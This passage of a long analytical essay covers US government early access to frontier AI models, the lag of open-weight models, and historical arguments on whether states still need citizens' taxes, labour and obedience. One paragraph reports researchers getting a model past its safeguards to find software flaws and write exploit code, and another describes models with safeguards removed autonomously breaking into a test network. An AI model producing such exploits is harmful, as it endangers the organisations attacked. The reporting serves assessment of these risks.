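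The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category based on skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models belong in it, using classified tests. Under the order, developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence, and a developer that gives no early access breaks none of its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this freedom to withhold early access as a possible gap in the order, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review too short to find the risks.

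Access for testing is weaker than access for use. The order lets the parties set conditions on the confidentiality and use of the early copy, so an agency might be allowed to test a model's hacking skills but not to hack with it. Some testing predates the order, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, examine major new models before and after release. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on June 5, covers operational use. The Congressional Research Service quotes the memorandum's instruction to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals". It sets this as a goal but doesn't specify how many days before anyone else the professionals should get the models.

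### Two models withdrawn and returned

A government can also create lead time by taking a model away from others. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

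Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could do it. If so, the method gave attackers nothing they lacked before. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the claim that government testers found the safeguards extremely strong also comes from Anthropic. But its approach is useful for measuring the gap in access, because a broken safeguard narrows the gap only by as much as it adds to what people could already do with other tools. Anthropic has since proposed this added ability, which it calls "capability gain", as one of four scores for rating such failures.

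On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for the public on July 1. So for two weeks no customer had either model, and for the next five days only the approved organisations had Mythos 5, while everyone else had nothing of comparable strength from Anthropic. The gap was short, but an official letter had created it in one evening for a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to.

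Anthropic later promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, but did not say how many days. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of officials switching off its models again would have created uncertainty around the sale.

### Who joins the partner programmes

Members of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cybersecurity model, are private organisations, so they belong to neither the state nor the general public. Their number depends partly on the government. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations, but the White House objected, citing security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Futurism,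 relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that one source worried the newcomers would use so much computing power that the government's own use would suffer. In that case, the dispute over early access was also a dispute over computing power, since the same chips cannot serve a bank and an agency at the same moment.

In July Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was setting up a programme named Gold Eagle, under which companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a model launch. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and a White House official denied it, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Quartz's summary also describes Fable 5 as still restricted, though Anthropic had restored it nearly three weeks earlier, so its details need some caution.

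The documents support a position between the report and the denial. They show that officials have had a say in who joins these programmes, but they do not prove that the White House has a formal veto over every one. The order has the government help select partners. Anthropic says that the June 26 restoration followed government approval and that the company still coordinates with officials about widening Glasswing. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model at first to partners that the government had vetted, after officials pressed it to do so. The German broadcaster DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for Mythos or on what grounds.

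In August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but it has kept the rules secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on September 10. It remained so on October 13, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, officials were still declining to explain it (The Information, November 2026, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). Anyone measuring the American gap therefore knows the order's 30-day ceiling but not the actual figure for any one model.

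### Models that stay inside the laboratory

AI companies are ahead of both governments and citizens because they use their models first. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The public could read the result but not use the model. A public dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, also from May, as unreleased and leaves its score blank.

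Every published figure for the gap between the best models and the rest is based on models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out whatever the laboratories hold back. The June order lets developers ask the government whether a model still "under development" counts as covered, but asking is voluntary. Officials may know more about unreleased models than the public does, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

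### How far behind the downloadable models are

Citizens who don't want to depend on a company's permission can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones is the longest a company or government can keep a capability to itself, provided someone keeps publishing the weights.

Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) estimated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An older version of its analysis found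 a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a finding that the lag was six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the lag is shrinking on its tests.

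Users of open-weight models have an advantage on safeguards, since a person who controls the weights can usually train the refusals away. They have less computing power, because the largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people rent them from a hosting company. A model that is months behind may still be good enough for the job. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users into working one-click attacks. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker needed to finish before users received the update, so it made no difference that somebody else had a better model.

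### Turning months into points

A gap measured in months is easy to understand but doesn't show much about the difference in ability. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 data insight on the index's frontier, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day gap is roughly 1.2 points and a three-month gap is roughly 3.5 points.

| Head start | Time | Points at 14 a year |
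|---|---|---|
| Government over trusted partners, under the June order | up to 30 days | up to 1.2 |
| Government over trusted partners, under the earlier draft | up to 90 days | up to 3.5 |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, by Raschka's count | about 3 months | 3.5 |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, by Epoch AI's average | 4 months | 4.7 |
| Government over a citizen who uses only open-weight models | about 6 months | 7.0 |

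The last row adds the full 30 days, two months in which only partners have the model, and Raschka's three months. The two months are roughly the time between the first Mythos release to partners in early April and Fable 5's release to the public in June. Another model might have a longer partner stage or none.

By this reckoning, the government's 30 days amounts to only 1.2 points, a difference too small for the index to detect. Epoch AI gives each model a range as well as a score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, or almost 11 points.

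The exchange rate has a larger flaw, visible in the table's fourth row. Four months should equal 4.7 points, but Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8. Part of the difference may be that the frontier rose faster than its long-run trend in 2026. Another part comes from the frontier rising in steps, because a laboratory's new model usually scores well above its rivals, which then need months to catch up. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score. On that day it trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro by about 6 points, close to what the exchange rate predicts for five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, although Kimi K2.6 was hardly any further behind in time.

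Epoch AI also seems to revise the index's scale. Its older analysis compared a 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its newer dataset puts those models less than 3 points apart. Subtracting a score in one edition of the index from a score in another is therefore unreliable.

### When ability jumps

An average of many benchmarks doesn't show whether a model can do a particular job at all, which is what a government or a criminal would care about most. The clearest case so far is a test the UK AI Security Institute reported on December 1, 2026, in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". The institute built a simulated company network, hardened it against attack, and did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security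 research to do so. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute's best result was an Anthropic model beating a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more starting access than planned. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so the task was still hard enough to show a difference between model generations.

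OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only that summer. By the exchange rate, less than half a year of progress equals under 7 points, but in this test it was the difference between never succeeding and succeeding every time. If an agency had received GPT-6 Astra 30 days before anyone else, its advantage on the index would have been about 1.2 points. But it could have spent that month breaking into networks that no other user of an AI model could enter, and no rival could have found and closed the same security holes. If the 30 days had fallen between jumps in capability, the same head start might have given the agency almost no advantage.

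For such abilities, a better measure is the share of time that the leader alone has them. If jumps in ability come n times a year and each lead lasts L years, that share is about n × L, provided each lead ends before the next jump. With one jump a year, a 30-day lead leaves the leader alone with the new ability for 8 per cent of the year, a three-month lead for 25 per cent, and the six to seven months by which open-weight models trail in hacking for more than half. Nobody knows how often jumps like the one in the institute's test occur, so these percentages only illustrate the method. They do show that the 30-day rule gives the leader an occasional advantage, while a lag as long as that of open-weight models comes close to a permanent one, in one capability after another.

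In the institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the break-in was $168, so the cost of computing power would not have kept an ordinary person out. The barrier for such a person is the safeguards on the public version, which the institute had removed. People who use open-weight models do not face that barrier, but they have to wait for a model with similar skill. If the present lag holds, one should be available to download by about the middle of 2027.

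### Ahead on access, behind on use

All of this puts the American government ahead of its citizens on lead time, and often on safeguards and computing power, but it lags in everyday use. Vaintrob found in April 2025 that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the difference was growing. In surveys, public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. Vaintrob attributes this to the agencies much more than to the models. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules, old computers and heavy legal requirements, and officials who try something new risk more than they stand to gain.

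These figures are more than a year and a half old and predate both the June order and the national security memorandum. Some agencies were already speeding up. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. Vaintrob also expected technology companies to keep an advantage in early access to the newest models, which the order has at least partly reversed. But access alone does not provide staff or replace databases. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for some of its new tasks. The order does tell the government's personnel office to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

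A slow rollout can easily cancel an early start. For example, an agency might get a model 30 days before the public but need a year to put it on its employees' desks, while a company gets it on release day and needs two months. The agency's staff would start using the model eleven months after release, nine months later than the company's. If models improve by 14 points a year, the agency's nominal lead of 1.2 points becomes a deficit of 10.5. Vaintrob adds that the same delay produces a larger gap in ability when AI progress speeds up. At 28 points a year, the nine-month delay would leave the agency 21 points behind.

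Whether the state is ahead or behind in using AI therefore depends on how many people a task needs. A few dozen specialists at the NSA can start using a new model to break into foreign networks almost as soon as it arrives, and the agency's head helps decide which models the early-access rules cover. Processing disability claims faster requires thousands of officials in many offices to change how they work, and how their delays affect the public is a question about the state's strength. Vaintrob's contract figures are consistent with this, since the military had most of the federal government's AI business and the civilian side was adopting the technology especially slowly. Citizens could reasonably worry that an intelligence agency is months ahead of them in using AI, and also that a benefits office is years behind.

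## Testing whether the state still needs its citizens' money and work

A government with better AI than its citizens may still have to listen to them, because it needs their taxes, their labour and, in a war, their service as soldiers. An old explanation of limited government is that people can refuse a ruler who needs their money, so the ruler offers them something in return, such as a parliament, an independent court or the vote. If this is right, a few months' lead in AI matters less than whether AI gives the government another source of money and work.

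### How England's kings lost the power to do without Parliament

The standard example is seventeenth-century England, as described in North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). People then expected a king to "live on his own", which meant funding the government mostly from his own property and customary dues. When the Stuart dynasty began in 1603, Crown lands produced about half of the annual revenue. But the Crown kept selling land to cover its debts, and each sale reduced the next year's income. Elizabeth I had sold a quarter of the land after the war with Spain, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest.

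The Stuarts therefore looked for money that did not need Parliament's consent. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. Charles I raised customs duties without consent, and in the 1630s the extra revenue almost let him rule without calling Parliament.

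Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. From then on, only Parliament could raise new taxes. It could also audit how the king spent them, and he could no longer sack judges who ruled against him. In return, Parliament gave William enough revenue to fight France. Lenders trusted the new arrangement, and government debt rose from £1.0 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

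Historians disagree about how much of this the Revolution caused. North and Weingast's supporters point to the fall in interest rates on government bonds, from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739, according to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*. But Sussman and Yafeh found in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the premium lenders charged for the risk of British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Other critics point out that Parliament had claimed most of its rights over taxation long before the Revolution.

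Cox (2012) accepts in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that many of the rules were old, but argues that Parliament changed how it granted revenue. Earlier kings had received most of their revenue for life, while Parliament granted William his customs duties for six months, then another six months, then a year. Cox measures the threat of losing revenue as T/(1 + r)ⁿ divided by P + T, where P is the king's permanent revenue, T is the revenue Parliament can end in n years, and r is the rate at which the king discounts the future. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.7 million as permanent. Parliament could stop the other £2.2 million within a year, so with r at 10 per cent the threat was worth 69 per cent of their income, compared with 7 per cent for James II. Parliament was more willing to grant money that it could take away again,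 and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their 1665 to 1685 average of £1.53 million a year.

The protections won in 1689 went to people with wealth, whom Parliament represented. North and Weingast doubt that the earlier revolt against Charles I would have succeeded if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. Rulers also tended to break their promises when they found a new source of money. Medieval kings mostly repaid their lenders, but Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich religious order, in similar circumstances.

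### Why movable wealth gets better terms

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) models how a government that needs revenue deals with citizens who can put their assets out of its reach. The model implies that the government may do better by giving taxpayers the policies they want, and that people with more mobile assets may get better terms.

Suppose a king wants £30 from a wool merchant, who could ship the wool to an untaxed port for £10. If the king offers nothing in return, the merchant will pay at most £10. He will pay the full £30 only if the king offers something worth at least £20 to him, such as a court that enforces his contracts. A farmer who would lose £100 by abandoning his fields has to pay the £30 even if the king gives him nothing. In general, the most a government can collect from someone without force is c + v, where c is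 the cost of escaping the tax and v is the value of what the government gives in return. When c is small, the government has to raise v to collect a large tax.

Bates and Lien were explaining the rise of western Europe's parliaments, but they thought the same reasoning also explained the limits of democracy, since particular private interests can gain control of policy by being able to move their wealth. Wages, like the farmer's fields, are usually hard to move out of reach of tax, because employers deduct the tax and few workers can easily emigrate. So workers' power over modern governments must come partly from something other than the ability to move their money.

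### Votes given under threat of revolt

One source of citizens' power is the threat of revolt. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and most other Western countries did the same in that period. The people who already held power knew that poorer voters would probably tax them more. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they extended the vote anyway because they feared revolution.

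The rich could have kept the vote to themselves and offered the poor money instead, but the poor could threaten revolt only in some years, and a promise made in a dangerous year might lapse when the danger passed. Extending the vote solved this problem because it let poor people set taxes in quiet years too. In Britain, taxes rose from 8.12 per cent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 per cent by 1927. In the model, if the poor are so well organised that they threaten revolt often, the rich can credibly promise to keep paying, so they have less need to share the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state before full democracy.

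A government's fear of revolution cannot be observed directly, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a proxy, since these could alarm a government whatever was happening at home. In two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found robust evidence that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights, and some evidence that war did too. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report the same pattern in Africa and in Britain's reform of 1832.

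The model predicts that a ruling elite would never need to share the vote if AI-assisted policing made revolt hopeless in every year. It cannot predict whether an elite would take the vote away from people who already have it, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that this never happens. They note that coups do occur, but reason that once people have the vote and have formed political parties, shutting them out again is relatively difficult. For an established democracy facing a large shift in power, the main uncertainty is whether shutting citizens out would remain difficult.

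### Armies that grew and shrank

Governments have also needed citizens as soldiers, and many scholars think mass armies helped ordinary people win political rights. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines why governments wanted such armies. It covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and analyses the 443 cases in which one of them was at war in a given year. It compares each country's forces before and after certain dates.

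They found no significant change in army size after the French Revolution of 1789, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army. The large change came after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Before the railway, an army of millions would soon have eaten all the food nearby and starved. After 1859, wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform, which had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century, was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles were becoming available, the share fell back to about its level before 1859.

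Onorato and colleagues then tested the technologies directly instead of using dates. Countries with more railway track mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The missile result is weaker than the railway result, because governments choose whether to buy missiles and great powers have fought few wars since 1970. For railways, other research suggests that governments expecting a war usually took control of their railways without building more track.

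The study is good evidence that governments use fewer people when technology lets them, but it does not show that citizens lose rights as a result. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany all kept universal suffrage as their armies shrank. This is some evidence that democracy can last, although those governments still needed their citizens as taxpayers and workers. Governments that need soldiers also do not always offer them the vote. Onorato and colleagues mention that the Chinese communists' army fought in the 1940s after land reform, a different kind of reward, had removed the landlords' privileges.

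### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already have a large income that does not depend on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely on rents, mostly from oil, which they can collect without taxing many citizens.

Michael Ross started the modern statistical debate in 2001, when he found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy in 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing different countries was misleading, because oil states may differ from others in many ways. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not make them more dictatorial. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that oil had become an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that had been going to foreign companies.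 On this reading, the effect depends on who collects the profits, so a country's AI industry can't be assumed to provide income for its government.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* reports a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. It also quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by whether the ruler faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler did, and he paid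 for public services, whereas the president's circle in Equatorial Guinea could keep the money.

### The same argument about AI

Drago and Laine apply the oil argument to AI that can replace most workers. They think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that earns its money from AI has less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers no longer increase its revenue. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, which still needs people to pump it, guard it and run the ministries that spend the proceeds. Oil also runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries. This last contrast with AI is slightly overstated, because chips wear out and data centres need electricity, but a government could pay for new chips and electricity out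 of its AI income.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument that citizens could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Governments adopt AI because it is cheaper, rival countries are adopting it, and software does not build its own political following. Crime may fall and services may improve. Citizens still vote, but the government depends less on their taxes and labour, so it has less to lose by ignoring what they want. The politicians they elect may also rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, so electing a new government could change less than voters expect.

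*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the worst case, which it calls a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. Throughout history, the rich have needed other people's work. If a country's output and military strength no longer depend on the size of its population, Carvalho expects elites to have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He thinks this risk would remain even if many firms sold AI cheaply instead of a few controlling it, because elites would still stop needing workers.

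The three accounts rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. They include no case of a democracy that lost its checks on state power because AI replaced its taxpayers, and no such case could exist yet.

### A worked budget

A hypothetical country with a national income of 100 can illustrate the money part of the argument. Wages make up 60, roughly the American share, and profits make up the other 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent, profits at 15 per cent and household spending at 10 per cent. Workers spend all their income after income tax, owners spend about 82 per cent of theirs, and nobody is both a worker and an owner. AI then doubles national income to 200 but cuts total wages to 40, while tax rates stay the same.

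| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Sales tax paid by workers | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Tax on profits | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Sales tax paid by owners | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Total revenue | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| Share that depends on wages | 72% | 30% |

Before automation, a government that lost all the revenue from its workers would have 8.8 left and would collapse. After automation, it would have 35.2 left, more than its entire previous budget. The workers' bargaining position is much weaker, even though the government is richer and has changed no laws.

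Suppose instead that AI replaces workers without making the country richer, so that national income stays at 100 and wages fall to 20. The share of revenue that depends on wages is again 30 per cent, but total revenue drops from 31 to 25, leaving the government short of money, as the early Stuarts were. It could close the gap by raising the tax on profits from 15 to about 23 per cent, but it would have to bargain with the owners, who can move profits and models abroad more easily than workers can move themselves. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, the AI companies would then win the concessions. Their data centres are harder to move, however, which gives the government some bargaining power.

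A government that owned the AI would not need to bargain with companies either. It would be like a king who lived off the income from Crown lands and never had to sell them.

### Why the bargain might survive

Norway is the best reason to doubt that government income from outside the workforce must weaken democracy. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue. The country has saved over $1.7 trillion in a national fund, or more than $300,000 for each citizen, and remains a strong democracy. They also report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and most of its people are extremely poor. The share of revenue from natural resources therefore cannot by itself explain why the two countries differ.

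When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable bureaucracy and an active press. Masi and Ricciuti's result suggests that this order of events matters in other countries too. Most rich democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI arrives, so the history of oil is more encouraging for them than for autocracies or new democracies. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well run as Norway, and that an AI-equipped state would need fewer people to govern than any oil state does. The second point is more serious, because Norway still employs its citizens in its ministries, courts and police.

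Institutions can also outlast their original purpose, partly because elected politicians benefit from keeping them. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. That is hard to explain if governments care only about people who bring in money. But pensioners still live among working relatives, and many of their benefits are based on their past work. Nobody has seen how long a democracy would keep paying a majority that did not work.

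The most direct remedy is to give citizens a share of the income from AI. If workers in the example owned half of the profits, and the same taxes applied, about 65 per cent of revenue would come from them after automation, close to the original 72 per cent. However, small shareholders could not withhold this revenue as striking workers can, because they cannot stop an AI company from paying its tax. Shares would restore some bargaining power only if citizens could sell them, or vote together on what the company does.

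A basic income paid by the government is weaker still. The government could stop paying it once it no longer feared the recipients, as with the payments that the poor did not trust in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Drago and Laine add that countries competing over AI may see such payments as money taken away from the race.

Cox's work suggests another safeguard: making AI revenue expire unless the legislature renews it. If the government in the example received all of its profit-related revenue permanently and only the wage-related part needed renewal each year, the legislature's threat would be worth 27 per cent of revenue under Cox's formula, closer to James II's position than to William's. If all of the revenue needed a vote each year, the threat would be worth 91 per cent. This would protect the legislature's power over the government, but it would protect citizens only as long as they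 could still choose the legislature in fair elections.

### What would show up early

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, and they would worry if the figures began to look like those of oil states. The measure is easy to follow, but it would wrongly flag Norway, a democracy with large oil revenues. It may also lag, because wages could fall for some time before finance ministries published the results. The share of national income that goes to wages should change sooner. It has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, so a fall of ten percentage points within a few years would be a strong signal.

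The number of companies paying the tax matters too. A government that gets 40 per cent of its revenue from thousands of firms can offend any one of them with little risk to its revenue, but it will be much more careful if three firms pay that share.

Recruitment figures would show how much the government still needs people's work. A fall in the number of soldiers, police officers or tax clerks matters more if the government does as much as before with fewer people, and especially if it can keep operating through a long strike. The fall alone means little, since armies have been shrinking for decades. In the past, a strike by tax collectors or railway workers could force ministers to negotiate within days. If such strikes stopped having any effect, citizens would have lost some power even if the government's revenue still came mostly from taxes on their wages. This test doesn't measure whether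 the remaining staff could refuse an unlawful order.

The clearest warning would be a change in the rules for spending AI income. A government might put its AI profits into a fund outside the annual budget, or sign a long contract that pays it in computing power. Neither would need the legislature's approval each year, so ministers would not have to ask it for money, just as customs duties almost freed Charles I from asking Parliament. Such a change could happen long before AI replaced most workers.

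## Testing whether officials and soldiers could still refuse

A government that no longer needs its citizens' money still needs people to carry out its orders. David Hume observed in 1741 that a tyrant might force his subjects to obey, but had to persuade his own guards. Guards may disobey if they think an order is wrong or expect the tyrant to fall. The people who work for a state can therefore check its power, and AI that took over their work could remove that check without any change to the constitution.

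Few officials refuse outright, because they could lose their jobs or face worse. Delay is safer. An official can ask for the order in writing, send a file back over a missing signature, or do exactly what she was told and no more. She can also leak the order to a reporter or a legislator, who may be able to stop it.

### When one refusal is enough

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is mostly a contest to shape what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers rarely want to fight each other, so each unit tries to join the side it expects the rest to join. This is why plotters hurry to take the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won.

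In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. They attribute this partly to soldiers and police changing sides more readily when the crowd isn't shooting at them. But soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing, so it is hard to tell how far defections cause a campaign's success and how far they result from it.

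A single refusal sometimes decides the outcome, but sometimes it changes nothing. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him and sent his soldiers in under other officers.

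The number of people who can each block an order therefore matters a great deal. If 100 people each have a 2 per cent chance of blocking an order and decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. With five people it is about 10 per cent. Real officials watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Most also can't block an order alone, because a ruler can go round them, as the Chinese army went round Xu.

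Refusal doesn't always protect liberty. In March 1914, while Britain's elected government was passing a law to grant Ireland self-government, dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than march against the law's opponents in Ulster. The officers kept their posts. Any design that makes refusal easier also makes it easier for officials to obstruct an elected government.

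### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a long conflict with the opposition parties that controlled the National Assembly. The Assembly can end martial law with the votes of a majority of its 300 members, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could get into the chamber and vote to end it.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes the officers who obstructed the operation. Troops set out for the Assembly by helicopter and needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross the airspace over Seoul. He refused at 22:46 because they would not say clearly what the flight was for, and then refused twice more. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to wait short of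 the bridge to the Assembly's island.

The police mostly obeyed. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Yoon phoned the police chief six times and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some lawmakers got in by climbing over fences, and others never got in. But the chief did not carry out an order to arrest lawmakers. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, also did not carry out arrests after Yoon phoned him to ask for help with them.

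Meanwhile soldiers had broken windows and entered the main building. According to Michigan Public's *In South Korea, insurrection charges are closing in on the president* (2024), Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces there, said that Yoon told him to break down the door and drag people out, and that he disobeyed. Yoon denied giving such an order, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025), but the Constitutional Court found that he had. Kwak's own part is less clear, because subordinates say in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* that he passed the order on to the troops, and the same paper's *Gwak Jong-geun* reports that prosecutors charged him with relaying it to two unit commanders. Nobody dragged the lawmakers out. At 01:02 the 190 members who had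 got in voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the helicopters would have landed at about 23:00, roughly two hours before the vote. Instead, they landed 82 minutes before it. The delay probably mattered, since lawmakers were still arriving, but nobody can show that it was decisive, because the soldiers who got inside also held back. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

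Won's account covers thirteen people who resisted in some way that night, and eight of them were military legal officers. Seven worked in one legal office, which objected to a search of the election commission's servers because nobody had specified a crime. Troops entered the commission anyway and photographed its computer system. The eighth officer told the 1st Corps that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no soldiers, though other corps did. Open refusal was uncommon, and the plan failed partly because many people obeyed slowly.

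Fear of punishment seems to have been one motive. In OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024), Kwak says that removing lawmakers was clearly illegal and that whoever did it would have to answer for it later. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection and also convicted five former military and police officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Asia Business Daily quotes the court's view that commanders who at least implicitly recognised an insurrection could not escape responsibility by citing their orders. Refusing one order did not clear a person of other accusations. In June 2026, Herald Business' *First probe of former Joint Chiefs chairman since arrest warrant rejected* described Hong as a suspect, accused of helping to send allied countries messages that justified martial law.

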